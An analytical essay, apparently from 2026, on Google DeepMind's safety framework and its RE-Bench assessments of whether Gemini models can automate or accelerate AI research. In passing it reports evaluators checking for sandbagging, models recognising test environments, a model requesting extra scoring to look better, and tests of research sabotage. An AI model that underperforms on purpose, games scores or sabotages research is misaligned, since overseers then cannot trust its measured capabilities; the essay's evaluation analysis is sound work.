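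| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 27% | 21% | 41% |
| Risk governance | 12% | 20% | 49% |

Google DeepMind came fifth overall, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and Meta. It had the highest score for setting security goals that correspond to dangerous capabilities, at 63%, but scored only 25% for defining precisely how it would meet them. These scores fit the framework, which calls for security level 4 at the automation level, though Google hasn't published exactly what it would do to reach it.

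Google DeepMind scored 10% for its policy on pausing development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each scored 50%, the highest mark any company received. Anthropic's score is now out of date, because in February 2026 the company removed its promise to pause unilaterally.

The scores apply to version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and do not reflect the changes in version 3.1. Some of the evidence predates version 3.0. The summary for Google DeepMind praises the governance councils named in version 2.0, although the study notes that version 3.0 no longer names them.

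The study is also limited more broadly because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. They call their criteria aspirational, and no company scored 50% or more in any of the four areas. They also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Two other ratings, which cover more than the frameworks, put Google DeepMind above Meta.

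Vague commitments matter more now that the law refers to companies' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be fairly easy to show that Google had released a model at the automation level without any review, but much harder to show that a review had wrongly found the risk acceptable.

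## How Gemini models are tested against the levels

By September 2026, Google DeepMind had published assessments of at least nine Gemini models against the two research levels, and had found that none had reached either. It ran new tests of research ability on five models and judged the other four by an earlier model's results. For most of the models it tested, the evidence came from five machine learning problems that would each take a skilled person several hours.

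### When Google has to test a model

Version 1.0 tied testing to effective compute because a developer can improve a model in several ways at once. If Google trained a model with three times as much computing power as the last one and methods that were twice as efficient, effective compute rose sixfold and the model was due for testing. The other trigger, three months of fine-tuning, covered models that improved without a large new training run.

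The time a sixfold increase takes depends on the pace of progress. In the example figures in Anthropic's policy, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold and a sixfold increase takes about ten months. If progress became twice as fast, it would take about five months. The tests would have become more frequent automatically as AI research accelerated, which suits a threshold about acceleration well.

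Effective compute is hard to calculate because it requires estimating how much extra computing power would give the same improvement as each new method. For the same method, that amount may be large for coding and zero for translation.

Version 2.0 described the frequency of testing only as "regularly". Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini 2.5*, which covers models assessed under that version, states that the company tested "at a regular cadence" and also when it expected or saw exceptional progress. The company didn't give the interval between tests, so outsiders could not judge whether its alert thresholds left a wide enough margin.

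Since version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind has tied its assessments to the first external release of a new frontier model. The rule for later versions of a model has become looser. When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it wrote that a later version would need a further assessment if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Under version 3.1 of the framework, a further assessment is needed only if Google also believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

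A model can therefore be much better than the last one and still not need a full assessment, as long as Google thinks it is still well below the levels. This avoids unnecessary work on models that are far below every level. It also means that Google decides whether to run a test partly by predicting the result.

The lighter check after post-training informs that decision. Staff look at the model's origin, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and they may run automated versions of the early warning evaluations. They compare the model with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of small improvements should not go unnoticed.

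Google can also test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if fast progress is reducing the safety margin. Under version 3.1, Google "may" run the extra tests, whereas they would have followed automatically from version 1.0's timetable.

### Google's own research as evidence

For the research levels, Google may consider how much it has accelerated its own research, in addition to test results. Google DeepMind's stated reason is that it does not expect others to put "significantly more effort into ML R&D than we do ourselves".

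The evidence is worth looking at because hundreds of researchers using a model on real projects will find abilities and failures that a few testers with a fixed set of tasks would miss.

It is a weaker argument for relying on that evidence. Google puts enormous effort into AI research overall, but it may put little into getting research out of one particular model, especially in the weeks when most staff are still using the previous one. More effort also doesn't guarantee more skill. After a release, thousands of outside developers try out ways of using the model, and one may build a better research tool than anything at Google.

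Google also has a conflict of interest in measuring how much its models accelerate its research. If it finds that a model has substantially accelerated the research, it has to consider stronger security and get a safety case approved before certain uses. The people who measure the acceleration work for Google, so they have a reason to underestimate it. Google also has a commercial reason to exaggerate it in public, because customers and investors like to hear that AI is making its engineers faster.

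Anyone with access to a released Gemini model can run a public set of tasks on it and compare the scores with Google's. Checking a claim about the pace of Google's research is harder, because outsiders would need its experiment records, details of how it allocates chips and probably interviews with its staff. In the framework, Google does not promise outside experts access to any of this, although METR's November review of Anthropic showed that such access is possible.

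Google DeepMind made little visible use of the rule at first. It reached its verdicts on Gemini 3 Pro two months after version 3.0 of the framework came out. Its published reasons for those verdicts, and for the ones on Gemini 3.1 Pro, include no measurement of Google's own progress. In both cases, the company used scores on test problems to judge whether the model "has been used" to accelerate research.

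### How RE-Bench works

Those problems come from RE-Bench, the Research Engineering Benchmark, which METR published in 2024. It has seven machine learning tasks, which METR designed so that human experts could make significant progress in eight hours. Google's testers leave out two tasks that need internet access, which the company does not allow in these tests for security reasons. The five they use include:

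- Optimize LLM Foundry, in which the model has to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing the model that the script produces.
- Restricted Architecture MLM, in which it has to build a language model without basic operations such as division and exponentiation. Standard designs depend on both.
- Scaling Law Experiment, in which it has to use small training runs to predict what will work best in a larger one. Unlike in the other tasks, it cannot see its score.

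Each task comes with a valid but poor starting solution and a good reference solution written by the task's author. As Google DeepMind explains, a model's result *y* becomes a normalised score:

normalised score = (*y* − *y*ₛ) / (*y*ᵣ − *y*ₛ)

Here *y*ₛ is the result of the starting solution and *y*ᵣ is the result of the reference solution. A model that improves nothing scores 0, one that matches the reference scores 1, and scores have no upper limit. If the starting solution earns 20 points, the reference 60 and the model 70, its normalised score is 50/40, or 1.25. A score of 1 means that a model did as well as one carefully prepared solution, but not necessarily as well as the average expert would in eight hours.

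The model has a total of 32 hours for each task, split into many short attempts or fewer long ones. Google's testers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with 43 attempts of 45 minutes and with 16 attempts of two hours. For Gemini 3 Pro, they used only the two-hour attempts.

The score reflects a model's best attempt rather than its typical one. The testers run 24 two-hour attempts at a task, repeatedly draw 16 of them at random and take the highest score in each draw. For Scaling Law Experiment they use the mean instead, because the model isn't given its scores and so can't identify its best attempt.

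Taking the best of 16 attempts makes a large difference. A model that finds a good solution in one attempt out of ten has an 81% chance of finding at least one in 16. The best score fairly measures what a model can do when checking a solution takes little time and effort, but it exaggerates what the model could do on a project where each attempt takes months.

In another respect, the tests may understate the models' abilities. Google's testers ran RE-Bench with METR's scaffolding and made only minimal changes to it. For the hacking tests on Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, Google DeepMind added several new tools and allowed 75 attempts at each challenge. Its argument that nobody will try much harder than Google applies to its researchers' everyday use of models, but not to a test with borrowed scaffolding, which a determined outsider could probably improve.

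### The assessments from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.8

| Model | Date | Framework version | Evidence on research ability | Average RE-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mid-2025 | 2.0 | Own tests | Below the human baseline |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 2.0 | Own tests | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3.0 | Own tests | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 3.0 | Results for Gemini 3 Pro | None |
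| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.0 | Own tests | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 3.1 | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 3.1 | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 3.1 | Own tests | Not in the model card |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 3.1 | Results for Gemini 3.7 Flash | None |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's best attempts scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions, and beat them on two tasks. In one attempt at Restricted Architecture MLM, the model found that it could use ideas from MLP-Mixer, an unusual design in the research literature that avoids most of the forbidden operations. Google DeepMind called this "a non-trivial insight" but said that knowledge of the literature had substituted for creativity.

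The model still fell short of the alert threshold, which was a set average score across all the tasks. Google DeepMind had put that threshold above human performance because it expected AI to match people on short tasks with little background long before it could do real research. The company concluded that the model had not reached the automation level. For the acceleration level, its answer was "likely no", because it had no dedicated test and reasoned from the automation result. The summary table in the same report lists both levels simply as not reached.

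Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, got its own full assessment because it differed so much from earlier models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports an average score of 0.96. It did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on some tasks and worse on others, and both models received the same verdicts. The testers checked whether the model had cheated to raise its score and found no invalid experiments.

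Gemini 3 Pro was the first of these models that Google DeepMind judged by the new wording of the levels. It scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on Optimize LLM Foundry and Scaling Law Experiment and about the same on the other tests. Google DeepMind placed its overall score "substantially below" the alert threshold but published neither number. The company now also concluded, without qualification, that the model had not reached the acceleration level, although it had added no new test for that level. It reasoned that a model below the warning threshold for automation could not yet substantially accelerate AI progress.

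The testers also read transcripts for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly to avoid looking dangerous. In several, Gemini 3 Pro identified its environment as artificial, but they found none in which it held back. On RE-Bench, the model used its last few minutes to request another score in case it came out higher by chance. That would make a model look slightly better than it is, especially when only the best attempt counts.

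Outside testers examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research, but Google DeepMind reported no outside test of whether it could do the research. The testers found the model better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models, though it did not consistently succeed at complex plans with several steps. Google DeepMind did not name the testers, and a reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter objected that this left nothing anyone could verify, whereas known institutions could at least have confirmed the basic facts.

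Google DeepMind published Gemini 3 Pro's average score three months later, in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). It was 1.04, compared with 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was still below the alert threshold. Some of that gain may have come from running Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode. If Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is the fairer comparison, the average rose from 0.96 to 1.27 in about six months.

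The most striking result was on Optimize LLM Foundry, where Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Google DeepMind described this as double the human baseline score, but it was probably referring to speed. The script ran twice as fast as the reference, but the formula for normalised scores gives only 1.23 when applied to these running times, or about 1.6 when applied to their logarithms.

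Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run its safety tests but published only a quick summary. For the machine learning research tests, this is a little harsh, since the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card includes two average scores that the much longer Gemini 3 Pro report left out. But the card doesn't include the score for each task, the margin of error or the alert threshold.

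Google DeepMind did not publish the threshold in any of these documents. If it stayed the same throughout, it must be above 1.27 and substantially above 1.04. But an outsider who saw only the verdicts could not tell whether Google DeepMind had changed it.

### Models judged by another model's results

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 3 Flash is less capable. This is reasonable, since if a stronger model is below a level, a weaker one should be too.

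The same approach was harder to justify in 2026. In the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), Google DeepMind said the new model "excels at agents and coding" but found no material improvement over Gemini 3.1 Pro in the areas the framework covers. The company therefore considered the model unlikely to reach any critical capability level and ran additional tests only for hacking, where earlier models had already crossed the alert threshold.

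Two months later, it gave the same reason for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the card for that model, also lists its scores on general benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 42.6% | 49.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long software tasks) | 12% | 37% | 49% |

Machine learning engineering is a large part of AI research, and a 50% higher score looks like a material improvement. Google could reply that it had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for safety in the stronger Deep Think mode, so the true gap may have been smaller. It could also argue that even a large gain would have left the model well below the alert threshold. That would be a reasonable use of version 3.1's second condition, but Google gave a different reason. Running RE-Bench again would have settled the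 question and cost little compared with training the model.

Google DeepMind returned to a full assessment with Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026. For the research levels, the company's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives a written explanation instead of a score. The model did not reach the alert threshold because, although it could complete individual coding tasks, it could not link them into a complete research project without human help.

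This is a strong reason to rule out automation but weaker evidence against acceleration, because researchers could still work much faster by giving the model one coding task after another and connecting the results themselves.

The company also tested Gemini 3.7 Flash against the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. The model could tell when it was in a test but could not get around the test's restrictions, so it did not reach that level. Its ability to recognise tests makes low scores on research tasks less reassuring, since a model has to recognise a test before it can deliberately fail it.

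A month later, the company again relied on earlier results for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports no material improvement over Gemini 3.7 Flash in the relevant areas.

### What short research tasks can and cannot show

RE-Bench is most useful for showing that a model has not reached the levels. Its tasks cover a narrow part of research and suit AI well, so a model that does badly on them could hardly replace a research team. Google DeepMind used this argument for Gemini 3 Pro, writing that acceleration was unlikely "so long as performance on this benchmark remains low".

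By then, however, Gemini 3 Pro's average score was slightly above that of the human reference solutions. It remained below the alert threshold because Google had set the threshold higher still. Google had good reasons for doing so, but the verdict now depended on an unpublished number, whereas a score near zero would have been convincing without it.

A model's failure to reach the automation threshold is also weak evidence that it can't accelerate research. Google DeepMind wrote in the Gemini 2.5 report that one set of hacking challenges could rule out fully automated attacks but not significant help for human attackers. People might still work faster on the parts of an attack that the challenges did not cover. Similarly, a model that fails to reach the automation threshold on five tasks might still save researchers weeks on work those tasks don't cover.

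A high score would not show that a model had reached the automation level either, partly because the tasks are short. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting through each hour of work without a mistake that ruins the project. It would finish an eight-hour task 66% of the time, but its chance of finishing a month-long project of 160 working hours would be less than one in 3,000. Human researchers make mistakes too, but they usually notice them and recover, and short tasks barely test this ability.

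The tasks are also much better defined than real research. Somebody has already chosen the problem, written code that works and decided how to score the answer, so RE-Bench mostly tests the coding and experimental stages of research. A research team at Google also has to decide which problems are worth the computing power. It may not know for months whether it chose well, and it can't try 16 large training runs and keep the best.

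The automation level also requires AI to cost about as much as the people it replaces. Google DeepMind accounted for running costs when it tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking skills, and found that Deep Think mode then did considerably worse than the ordinary mode. It reported no such adjustment for the research tasks, where the 1.27 result came from Deep Think mode.

The acceleration level raises a different problem, because the same result can have very different effects on the pace of research. Cutting a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47 would save about four minutes a day for a researcher who runs it once daily, and about 700 hours of computing time a day for a company that runs it 10,000 times daily. Google has to measure its research as a whole to find the combined effect of such improvements, as it did for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

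## Measuring acceleration inside Google: the Gemini 4 Argon assessment

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon. As well as judging the model against each level, the company assessed the state of its own AI research as a whole. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) spends about five pages on this and presents two findings:

- "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D."
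- "Some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved."

Google's model card for Argon lists both research levels as "CCL not reached", according to FutureSearch (2026), a company that uses AI to make forecasts. FutureSearch describes Google as still well short of its alert thresholds for AI research, and estimates a roughly 31% chance that Google will report crossing one before the end of 2027.

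### What the two findings settle

The finding on automation fits well with the verdict on the automation level. A model reaches that level only if it can do a research team's work without people. If every team at Google still needs its people, Argon has not reached it, whether "any team" means one team or all of them.

The finding on acceleration fills a gap in the earlier assessments. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind had no separate evidence about acceleration and reasoned that a model so far from automating research could not be speeding it up much. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for a similar inference, objecting that AI could substantially accelerate research before it fully automated it. Google DeepMind avoided this mistake with Argon by assessing acceleration separately.

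"End-to-end" refers to the whole path from an idea to a better model, so a faster single stage does not count.

"Significant" is harder to define, because the framework has included no number for acceleration since Google DeepMind dropped the 2x example. Google could describe a 30% gain as significant or not significant.

Google DeepMind's report has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation, but none for AI research, where outsiders cannot check Google's internal records.

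### How AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much

By 2026, AI was generating 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Human developers review the code. Google also said that AI agents and developers together completed a complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier.

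These figures cover the whole company, and most of Google's programmers work on products such as search and maps, so the share in AI research could be higher or lower. Even if the share is the same, it is compatible with the finding that research has not become much faster, because writing code is only one part of a research project and writing it faster doesn't speed up the other parts.

Suppose a project to improve Gemini takes 30 weeks. AI then makes the coding six times as fast, but people need an extra week to review its code.

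| Stage | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an idea and designing experiments | 4 | 4 |
| Writing and debugging code | 6 | 1 |
| Waiting for chips and running experiments | 12 | 12 |
| Interpreting the results | 4 | 4 |
| Reviewing the work and adding it to the main model | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 30 | 26 |

The project now goes about 15% faster. The numbers are invented, but any project in which coding takes a fifth of the time would give a similar result.

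Computing power is probably the hardest of these limits to get around. If researchers can write the code for three times as many experiments but have the same number of chips, most of the extra experiments have to wait. They still gain something because they can pick the best third to run, but how much depends on how well they can predict which experiments will succeed.

An older Google project, AlphaEvolve, shows the same effect with real numbers. In AlphaEvolve, Gemini writes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and Gemini then tries to improve the best ones. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), a Chinese article about Google's recovery, reports that AlphaEvolve made one matrix operation in Gemini 23% faster. This cut training time by about 1%, which implies that the operation took only about a twentieth of the training time. Halving the training time would take 69 separate improvements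 of 1%, and even that would not double the pace of research.

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which freed an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. That is worth a great deal of money at Google's scale, but it speeds up research and development very little.

The choice of ideas is another limit, and AI may be slow to remove it. On Google DeepMind's podcast, the mathematician Hannah Fry compared today's agents to climbers who are good at getting further up one mountain, and asked Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the company, whether they could find a higher one. Her example was the move from recurrent neural networks, an older design for handling text, to the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Kavukcuoglu thought AI might make such a leap but said he had not seen it happen.

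Review may be easier to speed up. In Google's coding product Antigravity, one Gemini 4 model, Carbon, plans the work and checks the code, while another, Hydrogen, writes and tests it. Google says dividing the work this way completes tasks 19% faster. Models could also take over some of the checking that people now spend time on, if people come to trust the result.

The effect of partial automation can also grow quickly. According to DeepTech, OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research and development tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Suppose a researcher hands a three-hour task to an agent, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. At a 23% success rate, the task takes the researcher 2.8 hours on average, barely less than doing it by hand. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, so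 the researcher completes such tasks about 40% faster than by hand. At 90%, it would take 48 minutes.

An assessment that finds little acceleration in October could therefore be out of date by spring, especially if agents run experiments as well as write code. Kavukcuoglu says Google already lets agents control some of the computing power it uses to develop Gemini and run experiments on it by themselves. He expects their share to grow.

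### Measuring the pace of progress

A company needs a measure of progress to find out whether AI progress has accelerated. Asking researchers how much faster they work is easy but unreliable. In its review of Anthropic's report, METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. A researcher may save hours of typing and not notice the hours spent correcting an AI agent's mistakes.

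Test scores have a different weakness, because old tests become too easy and old models often have no scores on new ones. A capability index gets around this by combining many tests into one scale. A public example is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The index's method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, an Epoch AI study that Google DeepMind funded and helped carry out.

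The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

where *k* determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *k* is 1 and the model's capability is two units above the difficulty, it should score 88%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *k* that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests together.

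Even with a good index, one new model is weak evidence about the pace of progress. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month, and a new model released four months after the last one scores eight points higher instead of four. Progress may have doubled in speed, or the company may have produced one unusually good model and then returned to its old pace.

| Months since the last model on the trend | Above trend after a one-off jump | Above trend if the pace has doubled |
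|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 points | 4 points |
| 8 | 4 points | 8 points |
| 12 | 4 points | 12 points |

After four months, the two cases look identical. Only later models can separate them.

Measurement error makes this harder. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on Epoch AI's scale, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the interval for this one model covers nearly six months of progress.

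Estimates of Google's rate of progress depend heavily on which model Argon is compared with. On a separate index, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 points, 12 more than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had come out the same month, and 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had come out in February. Flash models are Google's smaller and cheaper ones, and Argon was its first proprietary model above that class in over seven months, so the 12-point gap doesn't measure a few weeks of progress. The comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro is fairer and comes to about three points a month, but it covers only one interval between releases.

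If large models continue to come out about seven months apart, Google will need more than a year to get two more readings. It released three more Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, in the same autumn as Argon, but they can't provide those readings, because testing several models from one generation mostly measures the same research again. According to Kavukcuoglu, each generation takes at least a year of research, during which Google may release six models.

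### Investment as a rival explanation

If AI did not significantly accelerate Google's research, something else must explain most of Argon's improvement. The obvious candidate is more chips, staff time and management attention. This is plausible because Google had fallen behind and had strong reasons to invest heavily in catching up.

According to DeepTech, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in August 2026 that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and had no chance of becoming one again. The same month, Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) quoted an anonymous engineer who said Google usually responds to a struggling project with a huge reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". This describes Google's habits and isn't direct evidence of how it built Argon, but changes like these could produce a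 large one-off jump without any help from AI.

The timing also suggests that much of the improvement came from earlier decisions. Kavukcuoglu told Fry that the team had settled on its research directions six or seven months before the results appeared.

Argon also uses a lot of computing power when it answers. On Artificial Analysis's index, it averaged 62,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the same score with 27,000. A company can raise a model's score by having it generate more tokens, which costs money but does not require faster research.

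A model reaches the acceleration level only if its use has made progress faster. Google therefore has to measure the pace of progress and estimate what it would have been without AI. Two very different situations can give misleading totals.

Suppose Google doubles its research budget and progress becomes 1.6 times as fast. If the extra money alone would have made it 1.5 times as fast, AI made research only about 7% faster. Or suppose Google loses several leading researchers, which on its own would cut the pace by a quarter. If AI makes up the loss, the pace stays the same, even though AI has made research a third faster than it would otherwise have been.

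The second case is relevant to Google. DeepTech reports that Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and other senior researchers left the company during its difficult year. A flat rate of progress in such a year would be weak evidence that AI was contributing little.

It isn't always possible to separate the effects of investment from those of AI. Google co-founder Sergey Brin reportedly pushed the company's researchers to put more resources into recursive self-improvement. If Google buys more chips because its agents can now run experiments on them, the chips are an investment, but Google would have less reason to buy them without the agents. Anthropic's rule handles this better than Google's because it only requires judging whether automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling in pace.

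Google also has to decide which model to credit for any speedup. Argon could not have done much of the research that produced it, because it did not exist for most of that time. Any AI contribution came from earlier Gemini models and perhaps from a rival's model, since The Decoder cites a Business Insider report that some Google DeepMind employees were allowed to use Anthropic's Claude Code. Argon's high scores are therefore evidence about its predecessors. If Argon itself speeds up research, the effect will show in models released in 2027.

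### Kavukcuoglu's account

On 29 November, less than two months after the Argon report, the *Financial Times* published an interview with Kavukcuoglu. According to DeepTech, he named recursive self-improvement as a key factor in Google's recovery. He has also called Gemini one of the most critical tools for building the next Gemini.

Kavukcuoglu's statement and the finding that AI had not significantly accelerated research can both be true, although they seem to conflict. He was explaining why Google had recovered from a bad year, whereas the acceleration level compares the pace of research with historical rates. A tool can be essential without making work much faster than it used to be. Google's engineers could hardly do their jobs without a search engine, for example, but nobody would credit search with doubling the pace of AI research in 2026.

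Kavukcuoglu also agreed that Google had not closed the loop. In a closed loop, AI would propose new data, designs and methods, run the experiments, train and select the next model, and use that model to start the next round, without people. He said AI can do some of the experiments and training on its own, which matches the report's finding on automation. He did not know whether the process would keep accelerating or run into diminishing returns.

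Still, his remarks make the October finding look less secure. If recursive self-improvement was a key reason for a 23-point jump on an outside index, its effect was probably large enough to measure. It would be odd for the head of the laboratory to list it among the main reasons if its effect was too small to count as significant. Google's conflicting incentives could have influenced both statements. Google could help settle which account is closer to the truth by publishing its estimate of how fast Argon's development would have gone without AI agents.

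### The pace of progress outside Google

Outside measures show that AI progress has accelerated before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index began growing 90% faster in April 2024. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

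Both roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with a stronger focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. People developed these methods when AI could do far less research than it can now. The pace of progress nearly doubled, but the acceleration level would not have applied to any model because no model had caused the speedup.

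A single company can appear to move quickly on the same index when it is catching up. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.7 in September 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, a rise of about 18 points a year. The best score from any company rose by about 14 points a year over a longer period that began at the same time. Google's models gained faster partly because the company moved from a model without reasoning to one with it, a change other companies had already made.

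Argon looks like another case of catching up. It was a big step for Google, but it tied with GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, so it did not raise the highest score. Argon's jump needs an explanation if "AI progress" in the acceleration level means progress at Google, but not if it means progress across the field.

The leading models did pull ahead of the trend a few weeks later. Epoch AI reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record. At 14 points a year, that is about four months of progress in one step. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. Similar scores from two companies are better evidence of a real rise than one model's result, but they can't show that the faster pace will last or that AI caused it.

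The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from Anthropic, where METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate. DeepTech notes that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged by May 2026. Google's figure is close, at 75%, although the companies may count differently. Anthropic has since said that it has met its threshold for automated research, while Google reports no significant acceleration, so the share of code that AI writes is evidently a poor guide to the pace of research.

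The difference between the two companies has at least three possible explanations. Anthropic may get more research out of its models because it has put more of its effort into coding. Its threshold can also apply to acceleration that the company only expects, whereas Google's requires the acceleration to have happened. Google may also be underestimating its own acceleration. Public evidence cannot rule out any of these, and the first two are probably both true to some extent.

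The investment explanation for Argon also doesn't specify how Google spent the money. If it went to a bigger training run, AI may have had little to do with the improvement. If it paid for experiments that led to better methods, the explanation depends on how much of that research people did and how much AI did, which is what Google has to measure.

The larger the share of progress that came from methods, the more AI could have added. If methods supplied nine tenths of it, tripling the rate at which they improve would make overall progress 2.8 times as fast.

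Outsiders will struggle to check any of this if their estimates of computing power are wrong. Epoch AI measures progress in methods by combining its capability trend with data on the computing power used to train each model. If outsiders overestimate computing power by more for new models than for old ones, they will attribute gains from better methods to computing power, and could mistake a real acceleration in research for the effect of ordinary spending.
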